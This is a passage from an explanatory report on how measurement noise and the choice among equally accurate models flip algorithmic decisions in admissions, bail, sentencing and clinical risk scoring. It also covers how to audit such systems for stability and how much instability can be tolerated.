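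The researchers also argue that a real influence should grow as the two scores move further apart, and that their results show no such pattern. But the table behind this argument has the wrong signs for the half of applicants whom Model 1 scored higher. For example, when Model 1's score was three steps higher, the university admitted 5.3% of those shown the higher score and 1.6% of those shown the lower one, yet the table lists this as a negative effect.

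With the signs corrected, the higher score changed the chance of admission by −0.5 percentage points when the scores were one step apart, +1.3 at two steps, +2.4 at three, +0.4 at four and −4.3 at five. Among everyone whose scores differed by two to six steps, the higher score raised the chance of admission by about 1.1 points, from 3.1% to 4.2% (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 1.9). This is weak evidence of an influence, because it comes from grouping the results after seeing them, and the reversal at five steps is hard to explain. But it makes the case for no influence weaker than the paper suggests.

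Most of these applicants may have had no real chance, whatever score the officers saw, so the researchers looked separately at 3,561 people who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model and a different score from the other. The university admitted roughly 9% of this group. The average effect was about half a point, but the group was so small that an effect of almost two points in either direction could have gone undetected.

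### Why the experiment was allowed

Deliberately showing officers an unfairly low score would have been unethical, so the researchers used predictive multiplicity instead. The university had to choose between two models, and neither was clearly better. Model 2 did slightly better in tests, but it relied partly on older data that might no longer fit. So no applicant got a score from a model that anyone knew to be worse.

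The other safeguard was that officers read every application and made the final decision, so no one could be admitted or rejected on a score alone. An ethics board approved the study, and the admissions office, which wanted to know how much the scores swayed its staff, helped design it. The researchers still acknowledge that an applicant whose less favourable score was shown faced a real consequence.

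This second safeguard also limits what we can learn from the experiment about other systems. A university can most easily justify randomising scores that carry little weight, but those scores are also the least likely to change decisions. The same experiment would be much harder to justify with a score used to allocate livers for transplant.

The scores probably had less influence because officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background, and because the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, with no threshold attached. The experiment cannot show whether officers largely ignored the scores or took them seriously but discounted small differences. In the second case, a recommendation to admit or reject might still have swayed them.

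### Recommendations that moved judges

In Virginia's courts, when someone convicted of a drug, theft or fraud offence faces jail or prison, a probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for age, criminal record, employment and other facts. If the total is below a cutoff, the form recommends an alternative punishment. The judge sees that recommendation on the cover page but has to turn to the worksheets inside to find the score.

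Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just above and just below the risk score cutoff, who should be nearly alike in other respects. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison and received sentences about 23% longer. A single wrong entry, such as a date of birth, can therefore affect a defendant's sentence. Being under 30 adds 13 points, which could move someone well past the cutoff.

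Judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for an alternative punishment. This figure does not measure how often a recommendation changed the outcome, because a judge who followed one might have made the same decision without it. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that Virginia's judges also gave an alternative punishment to 27% of people for whom the form did not recommend one. The jump in alternative punishments at the cutoff is a better guide to the recommendation's effect.

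*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to study bail decisions. Court officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the law recommended release without a cash payment for anyone below 14 points. Judges never heard the points, so they could not tell that a "moderate" defendant with 13 points was one point short of "high".

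After the change, defendants just below the limit were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid cash bail than those who scored 14, of whom 16% avoided it. Part of this gap existed before the recommendations, because the "high" label already counted against people and because more of the defendants who scored 14 had earlier felony convictions. Albright attributes 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation alone. A scoring mistake would change both the label and the recommendation, so its effect should be between 6.2 and 12.7 percentage points.

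If errors moved 2.4% of defendants across limits like these, the same share as in the MELD example, and 6 to 13% of those moves changed the decision, about 0.1 to 0.3% of all decisions would change. This is a minimum because the 6 to 13% figures are net effects, in which opposite flips cancel. It also leaves out changes in the length of a sentence.

Albright suggests that judges followed the recommendations partly to protect themselves. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the law recommended release. The evidence comes from people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges already knew these defendants were low-risk, yet the share who avoided cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. If judges follow recommendations to avoid blame, a mistaken recommendation protects them as much as a correct one.

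Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Mistakes in either direction affected the sentences that judges gave. These cases resemble a flipped score, because the facts stayed the same and only the calculation was wrong.

Staff with less independence than judges may almost always follow a score. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that American immigration officers almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain someone, and suggests that their lack of independence may explain this. If overrides were that rare, nearly every error that changed a recommendation from release to detention would have led to detention, even though an officer formally made the decision.

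### Two trials of one bail score

Two randomised trials tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that is meant to help judges set bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the score and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases.

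The judge required no cash payment in 705 of 943 cases without the score (74.8%) and in 705 of 948 cases with it (74.4%). With samples of this size, the true difference could be about four points in either direction. Individual decisions can also change while the totals stay nearly equal. With the score, the share rose from 79% to 84% among women and fell from 74% to 72% among men, although these differences could be due to chance.

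The Wisconsin trial compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without one. It did not compare correct scores with wrong ones. If a score usually matches what a judge already thinks, showing it will change few decisions, but the same judge might still react to a surprising score caused by a mistake in the record.

The Utah trial had a clearer effect. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report how judges decided 9,855 cases with and without the assessment:

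| Recommendation from the assessment | No cash bail, judge not shown it | No cash bail, judge shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Other conditions | 15% | 16% |

Showing judges a recommendation for release made release about 8 percentage points more likely, while other recommendations made almost no difference. An error that removed a recommendation for release would therefore have kept some people from being released. But even when judges saw this recommendation, they required cash bail from 72% of people. These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

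The amount of other information the judges had may explain part of the difference between the two trials. Wisconsin's judge held a hearing at which lawyers could describe the defendant's job, family and ties to the area, while Utah's judges worked only from paper files. The judges also started from different release rates. Wisconsin's judge already released three-quarters of defendants without cash bail, while Utah's judges released fewer than one-fifth.

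### Steadier than the people it replaces

An unstable score may still be an improvement if the people it replaces are less consistent. According to Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026), more than five decades of research has found that patients with the same condition receive markedly different care depending on which clinician they see, in nearly every field of medicine. AI seemed to offer a remedy because an algorithm would give the same answer every time.

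Judges also differ from one another. Stevenson and Doleac found that a low-risk rating led to much more leniency in some Virginia courts than in others, so the consequences of a scoring error depend partly on the courtroom. One judge's decisions can also vary over time. Albright cites research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who found that judges set harsher bail after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The same person with the same file could therefore get a different decision a week later.

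These findings show that people are inconsistent, but they do not provide a human flip rate to compare with a model's. Researchers would have to give several judges the same file to measure disagreement between them, and give one judge the same file again, after the judge had forgotten it, to measure disagreement within that judge. The bail and sentencing studies above could do neither because they observed real cases, each with one decision at a time.

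A fair comparison must also measure the same kind of disagreement for people and models. A fixed formula always gives the same result when run twice on the same record, so this test makes any formula look perfectly steady. Disagreement between two judges is more like disagreement between two equally accurate models, which was 9% for the Catalan prison scores. To compare a doctor with a model on repeat measurements, researchers would have to give both the patient's first blood test on one occasion and the second on another.

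Even if a model is steadier than a judge, giving judges its score may not make their decisions more consistent. Suppose two judges disagree about 20% of defendants, and each disagrees with the score about 30%. Now each judge follows the score in a random half of cases:

| Who follows the score | Share of cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 25% | 0% |
| One judge | 50% | 30% |
| Neither judge | 25% | 20% |

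The judges still disagree on 20% of defendants overall (0.5 × 30% + 0.25 × 20%). If both always followed the score, they would never disagree, but every error in the score would affect their decisions. An organisation that wants the model's consistency therefore has to accept more of its mistakes. The claim that a model need only be steadier than people makes most sense when the model replaces them, and even then its decisions may be worse than theirs.

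Another objection is that a single model repeats the same arbitrary choice in every case like it. Suppose 100 defendants have similar records, and 30% of judges would detain someone like them. If a different judge decides each case independently, about 30 defendants will be detained, and usually between 21 and 39. If one model decides all the cases instead, and 30% of equally accurate models would detain such a person, there is a 30% chance that the court has chosen a model that detains all 100 and a 70% chance that it has chosen one that detains none.

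Each defendant has the same 30% chance of detention under both arrangements, so individual flip rates can't be used to distinguish the two. The arrangements differ in how many people a single arbitrary choice affects. Judges are not fully independent of one another, since a violent crime in the news can make many of them harsher at once. But a court with many judges is much less likely to treat a whole group harshly because of one arbitrary choice.

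A model's errors are also easier to find and correct because the model repeats them. Equifax could recompute every score that its wrong date had affected, and Kaya and colleagues could correct a quarter of a million liver scores with one formula. Nobody can rerun a judge's past decisions. But correcting a model's scores requires someone to keep the original inputs and the exact version that produced each score, and to look for the error before the people it affected have served a sentence or lost a place on a waiting list.

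## How to audit a decision system for stability

A stability auditor varies a system's inputs and model within plausible limits and records how many decisions change and for whom. Most of the studies described earlier vary either the inputs or the model, but an audit should vary both.

A hypothetical hospital scores 2,000 patients a year for risk of kidney failure, on a scale from 0 to 100, and offers home monitoring to everyone who scores 60 or more. All numbers in this example are invented.

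### The decision and its errors

The auditor first writes down the exact rule, including the threshold, any rounding and anything that can override the score. Here the hospital does not round, and the offer always follows the score. If doctors made the final decision, the auditor would count changed recommendations instead.

Next, the auditor lists every input with the size and source of its error. Quality control records show the analytical error of a blood test, and repeat tests of stable patients also capture biological variation. To estimate errors in recorded times, the auditor can compare a sample of handwritten entries with machine timestamps. To measure the effect of late records, the auditor can score patients with the data available on the day of the decision, then score them again with the late data included. The auditor should list blunders such as swapped samples separately,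 with an estimate of how often they happen.

| Source of variation | Typical error (standard deviation) | Points per unit | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.10 mg/dL | 20 | 2.0 points |
| Urea | 3 mg/dL | 0.5 | 1.5 points |
| Systolic blood pressure | 10 mmHg | 0.26 | 2.6 points |
| New training data | | | 2.8 points |
| New random seed | | | 1.0 point |

The hospital measures creatinine and urea in the same blood sample, and dehydration can raise both. Suppose their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The auditor then has to draw the two errors together. If z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the errors in points are

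creatinine error = 2.0 × z₁

urea error = 1.5 × (0.5 × z₁ + 0.87 × z₂)

With blood pressure included, measurement noise then has a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Independent draws would give 3.6, which is too low.

Times from a shared clock can cause the opposite mistake. If a ward clock is 20 minutes slow, the recorded times of two blood tests on that ward are both wrong, but the interval between them is right. Drawing a separate random error for each time would add an error to the interval that the real records don't have.

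### Rerunning and retraining

The auditor now repeats these steps 1,000 times:

1. Draw a new bootstrap sample from the original training records, as in the COMPAS experiment.
2. Retrain the model on it with a new random seed, repeating everything the developers did, including how they chose the inputs.
3. Draw new measurement errors for every patient and add them to the recorded values.
4. Score every patient with the new model and compare each decision with the original one.

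*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) suggests at least 200 rounds for the retraining steps. For a patient whose true chance of a flip is 50%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 200 rounds and about 3 with 1,000. The auditor should drop any retrained model that is clearly less accurate than the original.

It also helps to change one source of variation at a time. If 0.75% of patients fall within each one-point band near the threshold, the hospital's flip rate is 0.6% with new seeds alone, 1.8% with new training data and seeds, 2.4% with new measurements alone, and 3.0% with all three changed. Variances add, so the separate flip rates do not sum to the total.

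### What the report should contain

An average flip rate of 3.0% would pass the 5% limit that *RISED* sets for medical models. The same result looks different when the auditor sorts patients by margin:

| Distance from the threshold | Patients | Average chance of a flip | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 point | 30 | 46% | 14 |
| 1 to 5 points | 120 | 28% | 34 |
| 5 to 10 points | 150 | 7.5% | 11 |
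| More than 10 points | 1,700 | less than 0.1% | 1 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 3.0% | 60 |

For 85% of patients, the decision is almost certain to stay the same. But for a patient who scores 60.2, the decision has a 48% chance of changing, so whether they are offered monitoring is close to random.

To describe the worst-affected people, the auditor can report that 79 patients have more than a 30% chance of their decision flipping. This is better than reporting the single highest estimate out of 2,000, which will be high partly by luck.

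Groups can have different flip rates even when the noise is the same. Suppose 400 of the patients are over 75, and their scores are clustered more tightly around the threshold. Their flip rate is 6.0% (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 7.1%), compared with 2.2% (1.9 to 2.6%) for younger patients and 3.0% (2.6 to 3.4%) for all patients.

These intervals allow for the chance that another year's patients would be closer to the threshold or further from it, but not for mistakes in the error table. If measurement noise were 6 points instead of 4, the overall flip rate would be 4.0%, well outside the interval. The auditor should therefore repeat the calculation with the smallest and largest plausible errors.

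The auditor must also report which decisions were compared. This audit counts a flip when a decision differs from the one based on the recorded values, which happens for 2.4% of patients with the model fixed. Comparing decisions from two real visits instead would raise that rate to about 3.4%.

### Instability plots

Clinical researchers have standard ways to present the retraining part of an audit. Riley and Collins (2023) propose one, the instability plot, in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. The plot shows each person's original predicted risk on the horizontal axis and all the retrained models' predictions for that person on the vertical axis. If the model is stable, the points stay close to the diagonal.

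Riley, Pate and their colleagues drew this plot for models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. With 40,830 patients in the training data, someone with an original predicted risk of 20% received predictions of about 15 to 25% from the retrained models. With only 500 patients, the range was about 0 to 80%. The usual measure of accuracy did not reveal this instability, since the small-sample model scored 0.82 and the large-sample model 0.80.

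A wide range matters only if it includes the threshold. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with a predicted risk of 20% had a 95% range from 10 to 30%, but the threshold for high risk was 8%, so practically all the retrained models agreed on the classification. Riley and colleagues measure disagreement with a classification instability index, the share of retrained models that put a person on the other side of the threshold from the original model. In the 500-patient example, with a threshold of 10%, the index was about 15 to 20% for some people whose original predicted risk was 20%.

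Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability: the average risk, the whole distribution of risks, the risks of subgroups, and the risks of individuals. They simulated models trained on 100 people and found that 95% of the models had an average predicted risk between 42 and 58%. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ran from 14 to 85%. A developer who checked only the average would have missed most of the instability.

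### Whether to show uncertainty to users

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that every clinical prediction model come with an indication of how uncertain its predictions are. Regulators and guideline writers could then see whether a model is too unstable to endorse, and whether its predictions are less certain for some groups. Some tools already do this. CRASH, a calculator for brain injuries, gives one example patient a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, a similar tool, gives only a single figure.

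They do not recommend that doctors show the interval to every patient by default. A risk of 30% is already hard to explain, and an interval around it may confuse or worry people. But the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know the uncertainty, and one member thought it ethically mandatory to tell them. How much the interval matters also depends on the patient. A man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%, may decline a biopsy if he is 85 but want more tests if he is 40.

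Taking uncertainty into account can change a decision. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted model gives 5.1%, but the average over retrained versions is 4.7%, which is too low for him to want a biopsy. They regard the average as more accurate. An audit would still flag the decision as unstable whichever figure the doctor used, because both are so close to the threshold.

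It seems right to give the intervals to doctors and auditors and let patients ask for them. But these intervals cover only the uncertainty from the model's training sample. In the hospital example, a 95% range for model variation alone is about 6 points on either side of a score, and including measurement noise widens it to about 10. A doctor who saw only the narrower range could wrongly conclude that a patient was safely above the threshold.

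### A consistency score for single cases

An audit describes a whole population, but staff also need to know which new cases to question. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, propose a score for this that needs only a few models. Each model predicts the probability of "yes", and the threshold is 0.5:

consistency = |average prediction − 0.5| − average change after small perturbations

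Suppose five models give an applicant an average probability of 0.70, which is 0.20 above the threshold of 0.50. Small random changes to the input move the models' predictions by 0.05 on average. The consistency score is the difference, 0.15, out of a maximum of 0.50. If the organisation has a person review every case that scores below 0.25, this case will be reviewed.

The researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The versions differed only in their random seeds, and all had error rates within three percentage points of the best. The table is calculated from the paper's counts of outcomes:

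| Models averaged | Cases sent for review | Wrong and not reviewed | Share of all errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 6.8% | 45% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 3.6% | 26% |
| 10 | 30.6% | 2.9% | 21% |
| 100 | 38.0% | 1.7% | 12% |

Most of the improvement came with the first three models, which is encouraging for organisations that cannot afford 100. But the larger groups of models also sent more cases for review, in the 100-model version partly because its cutoff was slightly stricter. A single model with a stricter cutoff would also have missed fewer errors, so a fair comparison would keep the number of reviews the same.

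The score also predicted disagreement among the 100 models. With ten models, its rank correlation with disagreement was 0.89 in absolute value, where 1 means a perfect match. The distance from 0.5 alone reached 0.88, so the perturbations added very little in this test. With five models they helped somewhat more, raising the correlation from 0.85 to 0.89.

Even with all 100 models, 12% of errors had a high enough consistency score to escape review. Models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, which the score cannot detect. The results also assume that human reviewers are always right.

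The perturbations also poorly approximate measurement noise, because they change the numbers the model uses internally to represent a text, not a recorded value such as a blood pressure or a date. Before using the score, a hospital would have to replace these changes with realistic errors from its own error table and replace the 0.5 threshold with its own.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows what four remedies would do for the hospital. For abstention and review, it includes only flips between opposite automatic decisions.

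| Remedy | Expected flips | Cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | | |
| Average two visits for patients within 10 points | 50 | 300 extra visits | Systematic error, choice of model |
| Average ten models with different seeds | 59 | Ten models to train, store and explain | Measurement noise, errors the models share |
| Abstain when the chance of a flip is above 20% | 3 | 126 delayed decisions, 1,000 reruns per patient | Stable but wrong decisions |
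| Human review within 5 points | 1 | 150 reviews | Stable but wrong decisions, differences between reviewers |

For punitive decisions, the lowest-risk policy proposed for Catalan prisons is another option.

#### Repeating the measurement

If repeat measurements have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the average of n measurements has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging four measurements halves the noise, and averaging 16 cuts it to a quarter, so each further halving requires more additional measurements than the last.

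Averaging does not remove systematic error. Suppose a patient's true score is 59, one point too low for the hospital to offer monitoring. The table shows the chance that the hospital offers it anyway, with the same model in both cases, first for an unbiased laboratory and then for one whose error adds 2 points to every score.

| Visits averaged | Random error | Wrong offer, unbiased laboratory | Wrong offer, biased laboratory |
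|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 31% | 69% |
| 16 | 1.0 point | 16% | 84% |

More visits to the biased laboratory make the decision more consistent but also wrong more often. Only comparing its results with those of a better method or another laboratory would reveal the bias.

Repeat measurements also help less when they share an error. If a nurse takes four blood pressure readings in ten minutes, a stressful morning affects all of them. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the standard deviation of the average is

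σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For σ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, averaging four readings reduces the standard deviation only to 3.2, and no number of readings can bring it below 2.8. Rerunning the same tube of blood has a similar weakness because it leaves the patient's biological variation unchanged.

The hospital can save money by repeating tests only for the 300 patients within 10 points of the threshold, which prevents almost as many flips as retesting all 2,000. It should commit to using the average of the two scores before anyone sees the second result. If staff retested only patients just above 60 and kept the lower score, they would steadily remove people from the programme.

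#### Averaging models

Averaging ten models does little here because they all learn from the same training data and differ only in their random seeds, which cause a small part of the variation. If seeds caused all the model variation, averaging would reduce the expected flips from 60 to about 49.

Riley and colleagues similarly argue that random forests and other methods that average many models reduce instability but do not eliminate it, because the size of the training sample limits them all. They mainly recommend collecting more training data, which is slower and more expensive than training extra copies of a model but addresses the larger source of model variation.

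#### Abstention and human review

An auditor can base an abstention rule on each person's chance of a flip. Riley and colleagues suggest that it may be justified to get more information before acting if 60% of the retrained models put a patient's risk below the threshold and 40% put it above. They describe a study of chemotherapy patients in which Fanconi and colleagues flagged everyone whose uncertainty interval included the 20% threshold. At the hospital, a rule based on a 95% range would flag about 290 patients, more than twice as many as the 20% rule in the table.

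Abstention burdens patients as well as staff. A patient who needs home monitoring goes without it until someone makes a decision. When treatment is urgent, the delay could do more harm than an arbitrary decision.

A fixed review band is easier to run because staff only have to look at the score, but it is less precise when noise differs between patients. Someone with one blood pressure reading may need a wider band than someone with the average of five readings.

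Both rules create new thresholds. At the hospital, a patient who scores 64.9 gets a human review, and one who scores 65.1 gets an automatic offer. With another measurement and another model, about 117 of the 2,000 patients would switch between automatic decision and review. If the hospital widened the band to 10 points on either side, it would have to review 300 patients, and almost no patients would get opposite automatic decisions. But about 120 would still switch between automatic decision and review.

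Human review is most useful when the reviewer has new information, such as a repeat test or the patient's history, because a reviewer who sees only the same noisy blood result cannot correct it.

### What access an outside auditor needs

To repeat the hospital's audit, an outsider would need:

- individual records with the inputs, scores, decisions and the date on which each value arrived
- the exact decision rule, including rounding and overrides
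- permission to run the model on altered records, about 2 million times for 2,000 patients and 1,000 rounds
- quality control data and repeat measurements, to estimate the errors
- the training data and code, or a stored set of retrained models.

Developers seldom provide what an auditor needs to estimate model uncertainty. Riley and colleagues note that most published medical models let users calculate only a single estimate. They suggest that developers release all their retrained models or the original data with code. For a standard regression, the variances and covariances of its weights would be enough.

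Auditors often have far less than full access to a system. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a Dutch investigation of an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, in which investigators had only counts of right and wrong decisions for each group. Investigators cannot calculate a flip rate from these counts, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. An auditor who can run the model but has no training data can test the effects of input noise but not of retraining.

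If auditors have data but no access to the model, they can try to build a copy of it. Zaccour and colleagues found that this can work if the auditors know the model's type and settings and have enough data of the same structure and quality as the original data. For a model that predicts reoffending, auditors would have needed about 160% more audit data to get reliable results.

Their experiments also show how limited data can mislead an auditor, though the evidence is indirect because they measured differences between groups rather than flips. In one test, the reoffending model predicted reoffending 7 percentage points more often for Black people than for white people. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to the opposite conclusion, as did about 25% of samples of 500. Removing one important input could also distort the results. Artificial records, which organisations sometimes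 offer to protect privacy, consistently hid or understated the differences between groups.

Estimating flip rates also requires large samples. With 500 patients instead of 2,000, the hospital's interval would widen from 2.6–3.4% to 2.2–3.8%. For the 100 patients over 75 in that sample, the interval would be 3.7–8.3%. Artificial records would be especially risky because a flip rate depends on how many people are close to the threshold, and a small distortion in that number could change the result.

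An auditor can look for unreliable predictions with only summary statistics of the training data. In *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) developed an unreliability score that compares a model's prediction for a patient with that of a second model derived from the same data. They tested it on a model that predicts the risk of death after a heart attack or similar emergency, using a registry of more than 40,000 patients. Predictions in the most unreliable 1% were significantly less accurate than the rest. The unreliability score could help an auditor choose which cases to examine first, but it does not estimate how often a new blood test would change the decision.

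## How much instability is acceptable

An audit can show a hospital that about 60 of its 2,000 decisions would change with new measurements and a retrained model, but not whether 60 is too many. The hospital could judge that by adding up the harm the changed decisions cause, applying the limits that medical laboratories use, asking what reason it could give a patient it turns down, or consulting the law. These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, mainly because some count total harm and others consider each person individually.

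### The cost of a flip

The case for tolerating flips starts from how people choose a threshold. Suppose treating someone who would otherwise fall ill brings a benefit B, and treating someone who would have stayed well does harm H. For a person whose risk is p, treatment is worth

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is zero when p / (1 − p) equals H / B, and the risk p that satisfies this equation is the right threshold. *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests* applies the rule to patients having a hip or knee replacement. A clinician who sets the threshold at 1% accepts up to 99 unnecessary sets of tests for each patient who needs a transfusion.

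If t is the threshold, the same expression equals (B + H) × (p − t), so the value of treatment is proportional to the margin, p − t. If one unnecessary set of tests counts as one unit of harm, B + H equals 100. If noise then leads the clinician to skip the tests for a patient whose risk is 1.2%, the expected loss is 100 × (0.012 − 0.01) = 0.2, or a fifth of one unnecessary set of tests.

To get the loss for a whole population, let k be the loss per point of margin when a person gets the wrong decision, and let g again be the share of patients per point of score near the threshold. An error of e points flips the decision for everyone whose margin is smaller than e on one side of the threshold. That is a share g × e of patients. Their average margin is e/2, so they lose k × e/2 each, and the total is g × k × e²/2. If the errors have no bias, the average of e² is σ², which gives

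average loss per patient = g × k × σ² / 2

The flip rate is about 0.80 × g × σ, so halving the noise halves the number of flips. It also reduces the loss to a quarter, because fewer people flip and those who still do are closer to the threshold.

In the hospital example, 0.75% of patients fall within each one-point band, and σ is about 5 points from all sources of variation combined. Suppose each point above 60 makes home monitoring worth another £20 to a patient. Noise then costs £3,750 a year, or about £63 per flip. Halving the noise would leave 30 flips a year and cut the annual loss to about £940. If that improvement cost more than £2,800 a year, the hospital would do better to spend the money on something else.

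The loss grows with the square of the error, so rare large errors matter more than a flip rate suggests. The wrongly recorded dialysis sessions in Leipzig would cause less than a tenth as many flips as the measurement noise in the earlier MELD example, but about four-fifths as much loss. This assumes that every recording error shifted the score by the typical 10.5 points and that the loss keeps growing with the square of the error over that range. A laboratory that wanted to reduce harm might therefore check dialysis entries before buying a better analyser.

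Two equally accurate models make the same number of mistakes, so if all mistakes are equally bad, replacing one model with the other does not change the total harm.

### Where the cost argument breaks down

The calculation assumes that treatment and no treatment are worth the same at the threshold. Suppose the hospital set its threshold at 60, but monitoring is worthwhile for anyone who scores above 50. The 30 patients who lose monitoring because of noise now lose £263 each on average, and the 30 who get it because of noise gain £137 each. The gains offset just over half of the losses, so the total loss from noise is still about £3,750, even though each patient who loses monitoring now loses about four times as much as before.

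Badly placed thresholds seem to be common. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, a review covering measures of heart function, concludes that a published "optimal" threshold often just marks the middle of the study group. A doctor who uses such a threshold treats patients according to whether they are above or below the average of an earlier study.

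Other thresholds are just round numbers. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) shows that these can cause sudden jumps in mortality, and even ranges in which patients with worse test results are less likely to die. In recent intensive care records, mortality was highest at creatinine levels of about 3 to 5 mg/dL and lower at very high levels, probably because use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. If so, a small error near 6 mg/dL could deprive a patient of a very important treatment.

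A jump in deaths at a threshold shows that a flip there can be serious for the patient. It does not prove that the threshold is wrong, since a well-chosen one also allows for side effects and cost. It is also hard to check whether a threshold reflects what doctors value. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that clinicians' estimates of their thresholds do not match the ones they act on.

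Allocating scarce goods raises the same problem even when nobody has made a mistake. The threshold for receiving a donated liver depends on how many livers are available, so the first patient to miss out would have benefited almost as much as the last to receive one. If noise swaps two patients with nearly equal scores, the total benefit barely changes, but one of them may die as a result.

The argument is also weak when one person bears the harm and others get the benefit. A patient who takes a statin gets both the protection and the side effects, so at a well-chosen threshold the patient has little reason to mind which way the decision goes. A court that sees no difference between detaining and releasing a defendant has weighed that person's freedom against other people's safety, and the defendant still loses weeks of freedom if a typing error leads to detention.

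### Limits from medical laboratories

Medical laboratories already have ways to decide how much error is acceptable in a test. The Milan conference mentioned earlier set out three, and Ćelap and colleagues list the tests that suit each one. The last column of the table extends these three to models.

| Basis of the limit | Tests it suits | Possible limit for a model's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on patients' outcomes | Tests with a central role in decisions and fixed thresholds, such as glucose, cholesterol and troponin | A maximum number of extra deaths, missed diagnoses or defaults |
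| Biological variation | Tests the body keeps stable, such as sodium, creatinine and haemoglobin | Model variation well below the unavoidable noise in the inputs |
| Best available technique | Mainly urine tests | A flip rate close to that of the most stable model of equal accuracy |

Outcomes are the most relevant basis for a limit on instability, and the troponin simulation shows that such a limit is possible. It estimated how many patients having a heart attack would be placed in the low-risk group because of a given error, a figure that a hospital could accept or reject. But Ćelap and colleagues report that outcome studies are still lacking for laboratory tests, and they recommend limits based on biological variation instead. Setting limits based on outcomes is also difficult for lenders and parole boards, because they never learn what the people they refused would have done.

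A common rule based on biological variation limits the analyser's CV to half the CV within one person. At that limit, the combined noise is √(1 + 0.5²), or 1.12, times the biological variation alone. By the formulas above, this increases flips by 12% and the loss from noise by 25%. For the creatinine figures in the MELD table, the limit would be 3.0%, so the analyser, at 4.59%, would fail.

The same rule could apply to models. In the hospital example, measurement noise is 4.0 points, so model variation would have to be at most 2.0. New training data and random seeds together produce variation of about 3.0. The hospital could meet the limit by averaging many models with different seeds and roughly doubling its training data, which would reduce the expected flips from 60 to about 54.

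This rule has the advantage of not requiring a precise model when the inputs are too noisy for precision to help. But a clinic that measured blood pressure carelessly would get a looser limit, so the rule should count only noise that no clinic could avoid, such as biological variation. Credit files have no obvious counterpart to this. The rule also ignores the stakes, and would allow the same relative variation in decisions about prescribing a statin as in decisions about allocating a donor liver.

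A limit based on the best available technique is the easiest to apply. Under such a limit, for example, a developer who chose the least stable of the three similarly accurate models in the *RISED* experiment would at least have to explain why. But the limit is based only on what is achievable, and even the most stable model available may not be stable enough for parole decisions.

### A reason for the person refused

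Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant whom an equally accurate model would accept, and she asks why the lender didn't use the other model. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that accuracy used to seem like a sufficient answer because people assumed there was a single most accurate model. If many models are equally accurate, accuracy cannot explain why the lender chose one that rejects her.

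They object that nobody made a considered choice between the models. They call a choice arbitrary if someone makes it without thought, perhaps without knowing that there was a choice. A random choice is different because someone has decided, for a reason, to leave the matter to chance. They do not claim that the rejected applicant has a right to the loan. Another applicant may have been accepted only because the lender chose this model, and has no better claim to a loan than she does.

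Black and colleagues propose that developers first write down what an acceptable model must do besides being accurate, and why. For a loan model, the requirements might be an accuracy above 95%, the use of recent banking activity only, and nearly equal rates of correct approval across groups. Several models will usually meet them all, so the developer also needs a documented way to settle the remaining disagreements:

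- **A majority vote of the models** suits a government agency, which has a special duty to be consistent. It disagrees as little as possible with a model drawn at random from the set.
- **A new random draw for each decision** suits frequent, low-stakes choices, such as which advertisement to show.
- **One model drawn at random and then kept** suits private lenders and employers, because different firms will then tend to use different models.

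This makes the choice of model easier to defend, but may not satisfy the applicant. A lender that takes a majority vote among acceptable models can tell her that most of them reject her. That is a fairly good reason if 95% do and a poor one if 51% do. The argument also sets no limit on the number of flips. Even if the decision depends on the choice of model for only one applicant in a thousand, that person can ask the same question.

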